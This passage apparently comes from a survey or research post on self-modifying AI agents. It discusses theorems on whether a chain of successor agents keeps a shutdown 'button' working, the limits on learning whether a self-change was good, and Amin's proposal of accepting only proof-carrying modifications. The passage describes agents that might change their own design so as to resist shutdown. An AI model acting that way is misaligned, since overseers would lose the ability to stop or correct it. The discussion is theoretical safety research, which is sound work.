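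These theorems concern what the agent prefers according to its own beliefs, so by themselves they aren't enough to pass the button test. If each agent in a chain were wrongly certain that a later one would press the button, none would see anything to gain by changing its design. Demski and colleagues recognise that an agent that learns faces a related limit. It can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good one, because it hasn't seen all the consequences at any finite time.

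Others have kept proofs but changed who checks them. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs should accept only modifications that carry proofs, and suggests that progress in verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting. If the running system checks each proof itself, it doesn't have to infer that a claim is true from somebody having proved it, so it needs no release. But this approach gives up the parent's original aim of approving, in advance, changes that nobody has thought of yet.
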